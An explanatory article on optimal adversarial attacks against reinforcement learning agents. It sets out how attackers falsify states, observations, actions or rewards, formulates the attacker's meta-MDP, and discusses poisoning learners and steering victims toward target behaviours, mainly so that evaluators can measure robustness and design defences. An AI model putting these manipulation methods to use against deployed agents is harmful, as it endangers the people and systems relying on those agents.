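# Optimal Stealthy Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents

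## How a reinforcement learning agent can be interfered with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Atari video games and Go, and to control robots. A trained agent relies on constantly receiving readings from its surroundings and sending out commands. An attacker, which may be a person or a program, can tamper with these readings or commands to make a competent agent, called the victim, perform badly without changing its code. An optimal stealthy attack is the tampering that best serves the attacker's aim, usually to do as much damage as possible, within a stated limit on how noticeable it may be.

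### The agent's own problem

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward rule $R(s, a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

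$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Value can also start from a particular state, and then it obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation, where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Almost every method for computing attacks uses a version of this equation.

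*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent has 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. It earns 1 for entering the goal cell and 1 for every further step it stays there, and it loses 20 each time it enters a cell of lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best policy collects a reward on steps 18, 19 and 20, for an undiscounted value of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same three rewards would be worth about 0.45 at the start, because the first is multiplied by $0.9^{17}$ and the later ones shrink further. An attacker who discounts at the same rate values immediate damage more than later damage.

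Often the agent cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of possible observations and a rule $O(s)$ that gives the probability of each observation in state $s$. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Designers of Atari agents therefore feed in four consecutive frames to capture movement, as Behzadan and Munir (2017) explain in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. The best policy for a POMDP generally has to use the whole history of observations, but most attack theory starts with a simpler victim whose policy depends only on the current observation.

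### Four exchanges in one time step

A time step looks like a single event in the equations above. McMahan and colleagues split it into four exchanges, in a fixed order:

1. The environment enters a state $s_t$.
2. The victim receives an observation $o_t$, drawn from $O(s_t)$.
3. The environment receives an action $a_t$, drawn from the victim's policy $\pi(o_t)$.
4. The victim receives a reward $r_t$, drawn from $R(s_t, a_t)$.

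Each exchange is an attack surface, where the attacker can replace the value being passed. A dagger marks the replacement ($s_t^\dagger$, $o_t^\dagger$, $a_t^\dagger$ or $r_t^\dagger$). The attacker must choose it from a feasible set $\mathcal{B}$, which excludes values that are physically impossible or too conspicuous. An attacker may control one surface or several. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks in much the same way and adds a class for attacks on the model itself, which bypass these exchanges.

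A state attack changes the world. Someone pushes the car into another lane, say. The victim's sensors still work, so it receives a genuine observation of the altered state and responds with whatever its policy prescribes there. Everything downstream follows from $s_t^\dagger$: the observation, the action, the reward and the next state. What survives is the link between the world and the victim's picture of it. (The attacker could also strike later, just before the environment receives the action, and then the victim would be acting on a state that no longer holds. McMahan and colleagues assume the earlier moment for simplicity and say that their results cover both.)

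An observation attack falsifies what the victim observes without altering the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. A false position can lead the car to steer into a wall. The victim draws its action from $\pi(o_t^\dagger)$, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the victim's chosen action. When the victim would otherwise see the full state, this is a perceived-state attack. The terminology can be confusing because *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), like much of the literature, uses "state adversary" for an attacker that alters only what the agent perceives.

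An observation attack can harm the victim only by changing the actions its policy chooses, so a policy that ignores its observations is immune. Zhang and colleagues show this in a toy environment with three states. An attacker who always shows the victim the wrong state reduces the total reward of the policy that is optimal without an attack to zero. A policy that acts at random earns less under normal conditions, but the attack doesn't change its reward.

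An action attack, or attack on the control channel, replaces the victim's action before it reaches the environment. The attacker leaves the state and observation unaltered, and the victim chooses its action as usual, but the reward and next state depend on the replacement, $a_t^\dagger$. If actions are continuous, the attacker can add an error to them. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the attacker adds a vector whose components each lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

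Sun and colleagues point out that observation and action attacks both replace the victim's policy with a different one. If an observation attacker shows $h(s)$ whenever the state is $s$, the victim behaves as though its policy in $s$ were $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$. But the observation attacker can only make the victim behave as it already would for some permitted observation, whereas an action attacker can impose any permitted action, including one that the victim would never take. The action attacker also moves later in the step, so if the victim's policy is stochastic, it sees which action was drawn before it intervenes, while the observation attacker must choose before the draw.

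A reward attack comes last in the time step and changes the least within it. The victim receives $r_t^\dagger$ in place of $r_t$, while the state, observation, action and next state do not change. A trained policy does not use the reward to choose an action, so the victim behaves as before. McMahan and colleagues define the victim's loss by the rewards it receives, so by that measure a reward attack still harms a fixed agent, even though a car driven by that agent would still reach its destination.

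The lava grid gives a rough comparison of the first three surfaces. McMahan and colleagues let an attacker interfere without limit, but only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left. They compute the best attack for each surface against the policy that normally earns 3.

| Surface | Victim's value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The victim reaches the goal on step 18 |
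| State | 0 | The attacker can put the victim in lava, but the victim walks straight out |
| Observation | −100 | False positions trick the victim into entering lava |
| Action | −160 | The attacker forces the victim into lava |

At 20 points per entry, the losses correspond to five and eight entries into lava. The state attack's ranking is surprising, since moving the victim at will seems like the greatest power of the three. The explanation is probably that the environment computes the reward from the altered state and the action taken there. The reward rule penalizes stepping into lava, so a victim that the attacker places in lava and that then steps out loses no points. The ranking could well change if the rule penalized standing in lava, so it doesn't show which attack surface is most dangerous beyond this grid and reward rule.

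### Fixed victims and learning victims

Reward attacks become serious when the victim is still learning. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study an agent that uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next option. A false reward therefore shifts an entry that guides the agent's later choices. Their example is a chatbot that treats its users' mood as its reward. A hostile user who answers a friendly remark with anger teaches it not to be friendly.

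In a test-time attack, the victim's policy is fixed. The attacker can provoke bad actions, but when the tampering stops, the victim resumes following its policy from whatever state it has reached. In a training-time attack, the attacker can alter the policy itself, and the damage may outlast the attack. Tampering with observations can also be a training-time attack, because a learning agent learns from what it observes. In Behzadan and Munir's attack on Pong, the attacker could change the pixels on the screen but not the score, and used the pixels to steer a learning agent towards a policy of the attacker's choosing. Later papers often list this work among test-time attacks, although its main target is the learning process.

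A fixed victim is much easier to handle mathematically than one that is still learning. Its policy never changes, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, with probabilities that don't change. A learner's internal state changes with every step, and the attacker has to track that too. "Victim" alone means a fixed victim.

### Why compute the worst attack at all

In published work, researchers compute optimal attacks mostly to measure robustness, by finding the least reward a given agent can be made to earn. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the value under the optimal attack as an absolute lower bound on the agent's expected reward, given the set of permitted manipulations. The bound also applies to accidental faults. Sensor errors that stay within the permitted set cannot reduce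 the expected reward more than an attacker who always picks the worst error, and they usually reduce it much less.

An evaluator cannot find an agent's worst-case reward by using an attack weaker than the optimal one. Suppose an agent earns 100 undisturbed and 80 under some attack. The evaluator then knows only that the worst case is 80 or lower, and it could be −500. On two simulated walking robots, for example, an earlier attack that was considered strong made the agent stop and collect less than a tenth of its normal reward. The attack that Zhang and colleagues trained made the robots run the wrong way and collect large negative rewards.

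The same paper shows that these attacks can work even without a neural network misreading images. It computes an agent's policy exactly, with no neural network, for a small grid with a target and some traps. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one cell sent it into a trap repeatedly, so that its undiscounted reward fell without limit. An agent can therefore recognise every state perfectly and still have a policy that fails badly when the reported state is slightly wrong.

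### From single frames to whole trajectories

The first attacks came from image recognition, where researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents trained on four Atari games. It used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the network less likely to choose the action it currently ranks highest, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. In many cases a shift of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more, even though a change that small is lost when the image is stored in the ordinary 8-bit format. The method treated each frame separately and aimed only to spoil the current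 action.

Others soon found that the timing of an attack matters. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, altered Pong frames only when the agent's value estimate was high, which meant that it was close to scoring. About 120 such changes in a game did far more harm than about 125 spread evenly. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, matched the damage of an attack on every frame while attacking a quarter as often. Their second attack lured agents to a chosen state more than 70% of the time. They also formulated the full problem of choosing when and how to attack over a whole episode to minimise the total reward. Because the problem's size grows exponentially with the length of the episode, they used rules of thumb instead of solving it.

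Researchers got round that obstacle by looking for a policy for the attacker instead of searching over whole sequences of attacks. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, March 2019) treated the corruption of a learner's incoming data as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system subject to chance. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, July 2019) did the equivalent for a fixed agent and showed that finding the best false observations amounts to solving an MDP. It also identified the flaw in the gradient methods, which judge how bad an action is from the victim's undisturbed behaviour, as if the attacker were going to stop after the current step. An attacker who means to continue should value an action by what it makes possible next. Sun and colleagues call the older kind of attack "myopic" because it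 keeps the victim from its best move now, while a planned attack may allow a good-looking move because it leads towards a trap.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formulated the problem of false observations in general terms and proved that a standard iterative calculation finds the strongest attack on a fixed policy. By 2021, planned attacks were an established tool for testing agents, but optimality was guaranteed only for perceived-state attacks. In 2023, McMahan and colleagues extended the guarantees to all four attack surfaces, alone or in combination, by using a single decision problem for the attacker, which they call the meta-MDP.

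## Stating what the attacker wants

An attacker who plans ahead needs a reward to maximise, just as the victim does. McMahan and colleagues write it as a function $g(s,a,r)$, which pays the attacker at every step according to the environment's state, the action and the reward the victim receives. Let $\nu$ stand for the attacker's policy, meaning its rule for choosing manipulations, and $N$ for the set of attack policies that stay within the feasible set. Against a fixed victim policy $\pi$, an optimal attack solves

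$$\max_{\nu \in N}\; \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[g_t \mid \pi, \nu\big]$$

where $g_t$ is the attacker's pay at step $t$.

In this problem, $g$ is the only term that depends on the attacker's motive, and $N$ is the only term that depends on its powers. An evaluator can therefore keep $N$ fixed and vary $g$ to study how attackers with different motives would use the same powers.

The commonest choice is $g = -r$. The attacker gains whatever the victim loses, so maximising the sum above is the same as minimising the victim's value. McMahan and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants the victim to behave in a specified way, described by a target policy $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$. That attacker's reward is

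$$g(s,a,r) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \pi_{\text{tgt}}(s)\}$$

which equals 1 when the action matches the target policy's action and 0 otherwise.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an attack that produces a match at every step scores $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A score of 7 then means a match on 70% of steps, with early steps counting for more. But the score means little without the undisturbed victim's score for comparison. Suppose the target policy drives exactly as the victim does, except that it stops at one crossing. The undisturbed victim already scores close to 10, and the one step the attacker cares about adds almost nothing. This attacker would do better with a $g$ that equals 1 for stopping at the crossing and 0 for everything else.

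Exact matching also fails when actions are continuous, since a steering angle, for example, will almost never equal the target exactly. *SEBA* (2025), which presents an attack on agents that take images as input, instead picks one component of the action and counts a success whenever it falls inside a chosen interval.

### Why most evaluations minimise the victim's value

With $g = -r$, the attacker's value and the victim's always add up to zero. This makes it a zero-sum game, which game theorists have good methods for solving. The more important reason for choosing $-r$ is that the result also holds for other attackers.

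Write $V^{\pi,\nu}$ for the victim's value under attack $\nu$. The value-minimising attacker brings it down to

$$\min_{\nu \in N} V^{\pi,\nu}$$

An attacker with the same powers but a different aim must still choose its policy from $N$, and no policy in $N$ takes the victim below this minimum. The minimum is therefore a lower bound for every attacker with those powers, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants.

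The argument assumes that the value-minimising attacker discounts the future as the victim does. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, allow the attacker its own discount factor. An attacker that discounts the future more heavily than the victim may prefer to cause the victim a small loss now rather than a much larger one later, so its best attack may not reach the floor.

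The floor can also be too pessimistic for planning a defence. When McMahan and colleagues define the defence problem, they let the attacker have any $g$. The victim's designer chooses $\pi$ to maximise

$$\min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V^{\pi,\nu}$$

where $BR(\pi)$, the set of best responses, contains the attacks that do best against $\pi$ by the attacker's own $g$. If several attacks serve the attacker equally well, the minimum picks the one that hurts the victim most. Every attack in $BR(\pi)$ also belongs to $N$, so this minimum is never lower than the floor, and it may be far above it.

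In an invented example, a shopkeeper wants a delivery robot to pass his window. A fast policy earns the robot 100 points undisturbed, 90 when the shopkeeper interferes and −50 under the value-minimising attack. A cautious policy earns 60, 55 and 40. A designer who compares worst-case scores picks the cautious policy. If the shopkeeper is the only attacker, the robot then earns 55 points, 35 fewer than with the fast policy.

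It is hard for a designer to know that this attacker is the only one. McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker could lie about its algorithm to bait the victim into a policy that benefits the attacker, and a designer would find a claim about motive no easier to verify. The floor seems the safer basis unless the designer has good evidence about who would attack and why.

### Harm that the victim's value misses

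A guaranteed minimum value protects only against harm that the reward measures. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes a self-driving car that earns reward for arriving quickly and safely and receives a large penalty for an accident. A value-minimising attacker would try to cause the accident. Another attacker might slow the car at a chosen crossing to create congestion, or steer it towards a particular store, and the car could still arrive with very little reward lost. The paper's other example is a recommendation system that tries to satisfy its users, while the attacker wants it to promote certain products or suppress others.

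*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an attack's effect on reward can differ from the harm it does. The victims learned in constrained MDPs, where an agent maximises reward while keeping a separate expected cost within a limit. The attacker falsifies observations to maximise the total safety cost, so $g$ is that cost and does not include the reward.

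One victim drove a car in the MetaDrive simulator, where each step above 10 km/h counted as a violation. Without an attack, it averaged a total reward of 256.5 and 0.01 violations per episode. The weakest of three attacks changed these averages to 254.7 and 7.73, and the strongest changed them to 246.7 and 11.93. An evaluator who looked only at reward would have put the damage from the weakest attack at less than 1%. The harm is modest in absolute terms, since even the strongest attack led to an average of about a dozen violations in episodes of up to 1,001 steps. The count excludes collisions and does not measure how far over the limit the car goes.

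The results for a simulated drone are more worrying. The drone had to fly along a corridor for up to 300 steps, and Fan and colleagues counted the steps on which it strayed outside or flew too fast. As they loosened the limit on the false observations, the average count rose from about 9 to 256, so the drone was breaking the rules for most of the flight. Its total reward under attack also rose, from 829 to 964, compared with 1,137 without an attack. Ranking the attacks by lost reward would therefore make the most dangerous one look like the mildest.

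An evaluator who puts the right harm into $g$ must still decide whether to total it over the episode or average it per step. In another drone task, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 as the attacks got stronger, but the share of flights that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%. Shorter flights had less time to accumulate cost, so beyond a certain attack strength the total per episode fell. An attacker maximising the total would therefore have a reason to keep the drone flying, while one maximising the cost per step would not. Minimising value raises the same issue. Ending an episode early hurts the victim if the task gives a positive reward at every step, but spares it further losses if every step carries a penalty.

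### Making the victim carry out another task

Yamabe and colleagues use the term "behaviour-targeted attack" for an attack that tries to make the victim follow a target policy. Their attacker minimises a divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the attacked victim's behaviour and the target policy's, rather than counting matching actions. The attacker needs only recordings of the behaviour it wants. A second program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recordings from the attacked victim's behaviour, and the attacker earns reward when the discriminator can't tell them apart. This is useful when a behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a formula for $g$.

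They tested this in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, by pairing opposite tasks. For example, the victim has learned to open a window and the attacker wants it to close one. Minimising the victim's reward wouldn't achieve this, because an arm can fail to open a window in many ways without closing it. The attacker could shift each component of the observation, rescaled to a standard spread, by at most 0.3. The figures below are average rewards for the *attacker's* task over 50 episodes.

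| | Victim opens, attacker wants it closed | Victim closes, attacker wants it open |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 947 | 322 |
| Matching the target one step at a time | 1,666 | 515 |
| Planned attack using the task's reward | 4,505 | 506 |
| Imitation of 20 recorded episodes | 3,962 | 566 |
| A policy trained for the attacker's task | 4,543 | 4,508 |

In the first column, imitation alone made the victim earn 87% of what a purpose-trained policy earns, on a task the victim had never learned. The myopic step-by-step attack did far worse, even with full access to the victim's network.

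Every attack in the second column failed. Yamabe and colleagues think the victim's behaviour was too far from the target for any sequence of small falsifications to produce it. They saw similarly weak results when the attacker wanted a drawer opened or a door locked. A behaviour-targeted result therefore applies only to one victim and one target, so an evaluator can't infer from the second column that the victim is safe from attacks with a different target.

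The same experiments show the danger of defending only against attackers with $g = -r$. When attackers were rewarded for making a victim that had learned to open windows close them, the best attack earned 4,505 against an undefended victim and 4,270 against one trained against value-minimising attackers. The reward fell to 485 against a victim trained to respond similarly to similar observations, a method known as smoothing.

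Smoothing doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's aim, and Yamabe and colleagues prove a bound that explains why. Let $R_{\text{tgt}}$ be any reward the attacker might assign to the victim's behaviour, with upper bound $\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}}$, and let $\pi \circ \nu$ be the victim's policy as the attack distorts it. The attacker's gain over leaving the victim alone satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}} \left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] \right)^{1/2}$$

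Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart using data, and the expectation is over the states that the undisturbed victim visits at time $t$. If false observations barely change the victim's choice of action, no attacker of this kind gains much, whatever its goal. Setting $R_{\text{tgt}} = -R$ gives the value-minimising attacker as a special case. On one of the drawer tasks, smoothing stopped the attack almost completely but also made the victim much worse at its own job.

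### Objectives that an attacker can meet emptily

In McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker's score at each step is $g(s_t^\dagger, a_t^\dagger, r_t^\dagger)$, which uses the state, action and reward *after* the attacker has altered them. Some attackers can therefore raise their score just by altering these values, so a high score doesn't always mean that the victim has done anything wrong.

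| Attack surface | Scoring by $g = -r$ | Scoring by matches with a target policy |
|---|---|---|
| State | The attacker moves the world to states where the victim earns less | The attacker can move the world to states where the victim already agrees with the target |
| Observation | The victim chooses actions that earn less | The victim itself chooses the target's actions |
| Action | The environment receives actions that earn less | The attacker substitutes the target's action, whatever the victim chose |
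| Reward | The attacker reports lower rewards, and behaviour does not change | The attacker has no influence, because a fixed victim acts as before |

The lava grid shows how misleading a reward attack can be. Suppose the attacker could replace every reward with −20, the penalty for entering lava. Over 20 steps the victim would receive −400, far worse than the −160 it received when an attacker controlled its actions. But it would still walk its usual route, and its true total reward would be 3. The −400 would not reflect what happened on the grid, though it would matter if somebody used the received rewards, for instance to retrain the agent or to decide whether to switch it off.

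Substituting actions is different because the attacker can produce the target behavior directly, as when someone takes over a car's steering and drives it to a store. If the feasible set allows the target's action, the attacker would get a perfect matching score against any victim, so the score can't be used to compare how easily victims are manipulated. For that comparison, the evaluator has to score the action the victim intended. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes intended from executed actions in an attack on a victim that is still learning. The attacker replaces the victim's action only when it falls outside a target set, so a replacement never counts as a success in itself.

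Observation attacks avoid both problems because the state, action and reward that enter $g$ are all genuine. The worst-case value that Zhang and colleagues define for false observations therefore measures rewards the victim actually earned.

Russo and Proutiere use another convention for action attacks. The victim's reward is $r(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action the victim *intended*, even though the environment responds to the attacker's replacement. They have in mind control systems that calculate the reward from their own measurements. The victim can't measure the replacement, so it can't use the reward to detect the attack.

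This choice also changes what counts as damage. Replacing an action has no effect on the reward for that step, so the attacker can do harm only by sending the environment into worse states later on. Russo and Proutiere's upper bound on the victim's loss has the factor

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is zero when $\gamma = 0$, that is, when only the current step counts. The corresponding factor in Zhang and colleagues' bound for false observations is

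$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]$$

and the extra 1 allows for harm in the current step, because a false observation changes the victim's own choice of action and so its immediate reward. On the lava grid, a victim whose reward followed its intended action would pay nothing when the attacker pushed it into lava. It would pay only for lava it had meant to enter, and most of the 160-point loss might disappear from the record while the victim took exactly the same path.

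An evaluator should decide whether to count true or received reward before computing any attack. True reward, calculated from the actual state and the action the environment carried out, is the natural measure of damage. Received reward is the right choice for studying what a learner would learn from or what a monitor would observe. The two totals are the same if the attacker can alter only observations, but they can differ widely if the attacker can alter actions or rewards, and the evaluator should then report both.

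## Building the attacker's decision problem

An attacker with a reward function $g$ still needs a rule for choosing its manipulations. Since the attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment, finding the best rule means solving a second MDP.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took this step in a different setting. They studied two-player games between simulated robots, where the attacker controls the victim's opponent and cannot touch the victim's sensors or commands. If the victim has a fixed policy $\pi_v$, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP with the transition rule

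$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the opponent's action, $a_v$ is the victim's, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the game's next state. The victim's move is now just another source of chance. In one game, the victim had to run past its opponent to a finish line. An opponent trained against the fixed victim won 86% of the time without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues also give a practical reason for assuming a fixed victim: developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

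An attacker that tampers with the victim's signals needs a more detailed model because it can intervene at four points in each step and learns something new before each one.

### Four decisions in every step

McMahan and colleagues call these points subtimes and give the attacker a separate decision at each. The states of their meta-MDP, called meta-states, record what has happened so far in the current step:

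$$\overline{S} = S \,\cup\, (S \times \mathcal{O}) \,\cup\, (S \times \mathcal{O} \times A) \,\cup\, (S \times \mathcal{O} \times A \times \mathcal{R})$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards. In each meta-state, the attacker can choose any manipulation in the feasible set. Chance then determines the next meta-state.

| Meta-state | Attacker chooses | Chance then supplies | Next meta-state |
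|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $s^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s)$ | an observation $o$ from $O(s^\dagger)$ | $(s^\dagger, o)$ |
| $(s,o)$ | $o^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,o)$ | an action $a$ from $\pi(o^\dagger)$ | $(s, o^\dagger, a)$ |
| $(s,o,a)$ | $a^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,o,a)$ | a reward $r$ from $R(s,a^\dagger)$ | $(s,o,a^\dagger,r)$ |
| $(s,o,a,r)$ | $r^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,o,a,r)$ | a state $s'$ from $P(s,a)$ | $s'$ |

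For example, suppose the victim on the lava grid is in cell X, with lava directly below, and the attacker controls only observations. The step starts in meta-state X, which becomes (X, X) when the environment generates a truthful observation. The attacker replaces that observation with cell Y, where the victim's policy is to go down, giving (X, Y). The victim chooses "down", giving (X, Y, down). The reward is −20, giving (X, Y, down, −20), and the next state is the lava cell.

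The attacker's pay arrives only at the fourth subtime, when it receives $g(s,a,r^\dagger)$. It receives 0 at the other three. Since one step of the original environment now takes four steps of the meta-MDP, McMahan and colleagues slow the discounting to match, with

$$\overline{\gamma} = \gamma^{1/4}$$

so that four subtimes together discount by $\gamma$. The match is exact between one step and the next, but there is a small offset within each step. If the first subtime of step 0 has index 0, the pay for step $t$ arrives at index $4t+3$, and its discount factor is

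$$\overline{\gamma}^{\,4t+3} = \gamma^{3/4}\,\gamma^t$$

Every attacker reward therefore carries the same extra factor, $\gamma^{3/4}$. This positive constant doesn't change which attack is best, but it scales the value a solver returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is about 0.924, so an attack that reduces the victim's discounted return by 100 points has a value of 92.4 in the meta-MDP. An evaluator should divide the result by $\gamma^{3/4}$ before reporting it.

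When an attacker controls several surfaces, each manipulation overwrites the original value, so the $s$ in $(s,o)$ is the state *after* any state attack. McMahan and colleagues' pseudo-code instead feeds the unaltered values to the attack policy, which does not match their definition. Implementations should follow the definition. Overwriting also limits which rules a feasible set can express. Under a rule such as "alter at most one thing per step", the attacker would need to know whether it had already changed the state during that step. The meta-state does not record this, so the evaluator would have to add a marker for it.

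### Why the attacker need not remember earlier steps

The meta-MDP is Markovian because the meta-state contains everything that affects what happens next. For instance, an attacker about to replace an action has to know the state, since moving left is harmful only if something harmful lies to the left. At that point the observation no longer affects the reward or the next state, but it stays in the meta-state because the feasible set may depend on it, as when a replacement action has to look reasonable given what the victim saw.

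Once the attacker receives the next state, it can discard the values it stored earlier, because the environment's future depends only on that state and the victim's next action depends only on its next observation. The attacker therefore stores at most four values at a time, however long the attack lasts.

From this, McMahan and colleagues conclude that some optimal attack is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same meta-state. Such a policy exists for every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions. An attack that randomises between two manipulations earns a weighted average of what they are worth, which can't exceed the better of the two, so the attacker loses nothing by always choosing that one. Nor does the time matter, because the problem ahead looks the same whenever the attacker reaches a given meta-state. (The lava grid, with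 its 20-step limit, is an exception. Luring the victim towards distant lava is pointless with two steps left, so there the meta-state has to include the time.)

This result lets an evaluator find the worst case without searching the attacks in $N$, the set of all attack policies, that randomise or react to the whole history. It requires that any limit on the attacker be expressible through the feasible sets. A cap on the total number of manipulations, for example, is not, because it depends on earlier steps that the meta-state does not record.

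The attacker in this model also sees the true state, even when the victim receives only a partial observation, and it sees each action and reward before deciding whether to replace it. Few real attackers would have this much information. The assumption makes measurements of robustness conservative, because an attacker with the same feasible manipulations and less information can do no better.

### What the attacker knows when it chooses

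It is possible to write the whole meta-MDP as one equation. Let $W(s)$ be the most the attacker can expect to earn from the moment the environment reaches $s$, without the extra factor $\gamma^{3/4}$. Then

$$W(s) = \max_{s^\dagger} \mathbb{E}_{o}\, \max_{o^\dagger} \mathbb{E}_{a}\, \max_{a^\dagger} \mathbb{E}_{r} \Big[ \max_{r^\dagger} g(s^\dagger, a^\dagger, r^\dagger) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} W(s') \Big]$$

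Each maximum is over the feasible set at that subtime, and each expectation is over the corresponding draw in the table. If a maximum is to the right of an expectation, the attacker makes that choice after seeing the draw.

The order matters for action attacks on a victim with a stochastic policy. The attacker in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* also faces an MDP with the victim built in, but it chooses its error $\delta$ from the state alone, before it knows which action the victim has drawn. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of carrying out action $a$ in state $s$ while the attack continues, that attacker brings the victim's value down to

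$$\min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\big[Q(s, a + \delta)\big]$$

whereas an attacker in the meta-MDP who can add the same errors achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, Q(s, a + \delta)\Big]$$

For the same $Q$, this is never higher than the previous expression and can be much lower. Suppose a car avoids an obstacle by steering to $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and crashes if the executed steering is between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. An attacker who can shift the steering by 0.5 and sees the draw can push it towards the middle and cause a crash every time. An attacker who has to choose the shift beforehand guesses the wrong direction half the time, so the car crashes in only half the cases. With a deterministic victim, the two attackers are equally powerful. When comparing worst-case values from different papers for stochastic victims, an evaluator should check whether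 each attacker sees the draw before choosing the shift.

The equation also shows that reward attacks need no planning against this kind of victim. The false reward $r^\dagger$ affects only the attacker's own reward for the current step, so the attacker can choose the feasible value that maximizes that reward. The other three manipulations can influence the next state, so the attacker has to consider their later effects.

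### When the attacker can change only observations

McMahan and colleagues model attacks on a single surface by giving the attacker only one option on every other surface. For example, they rule out action attacks by setting $\mathcal{B}(s,o,a) = \{a\}$, so the attacker must pass on the victim's action unchanged. If the victim would normally observe the full state and the attacker can falsify only that observation, the result is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues, who write $B(s)$ for the set of states that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$.

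With $g = -r$, the long equation for $W$ reduces to a recursion for the victim's worst-case value $\tilde V = -W$:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V(s') \Big]$$

This is the victim's ordinary Bellman equation, except that the action depends on the reported state $\hat s$, and the attacker picks the report that minimizes the victim's expected return. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the attacker reduces the value of the normally optimal policy from 100 to 0. The random policy keeps its value of 50 because every report leads to the same expected return.

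To prove that the recursion gives the true worst case, Zhang and colleagues construct an MDP in which the attacker's actions are reports. The attacker can report any state, but it receives a reward $C$ for reports outside $B(s)$, low enough that an optimal attack never uses them. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst total an attacker can get from permitted reports is −10, so any $C$ below −10 makes a single forbidden report worse than any sequence of permitted ones. The result is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the optimal attack. This attack gives the victim the lowest possible value from every starting state, so the evaluator needs to compute it only once.

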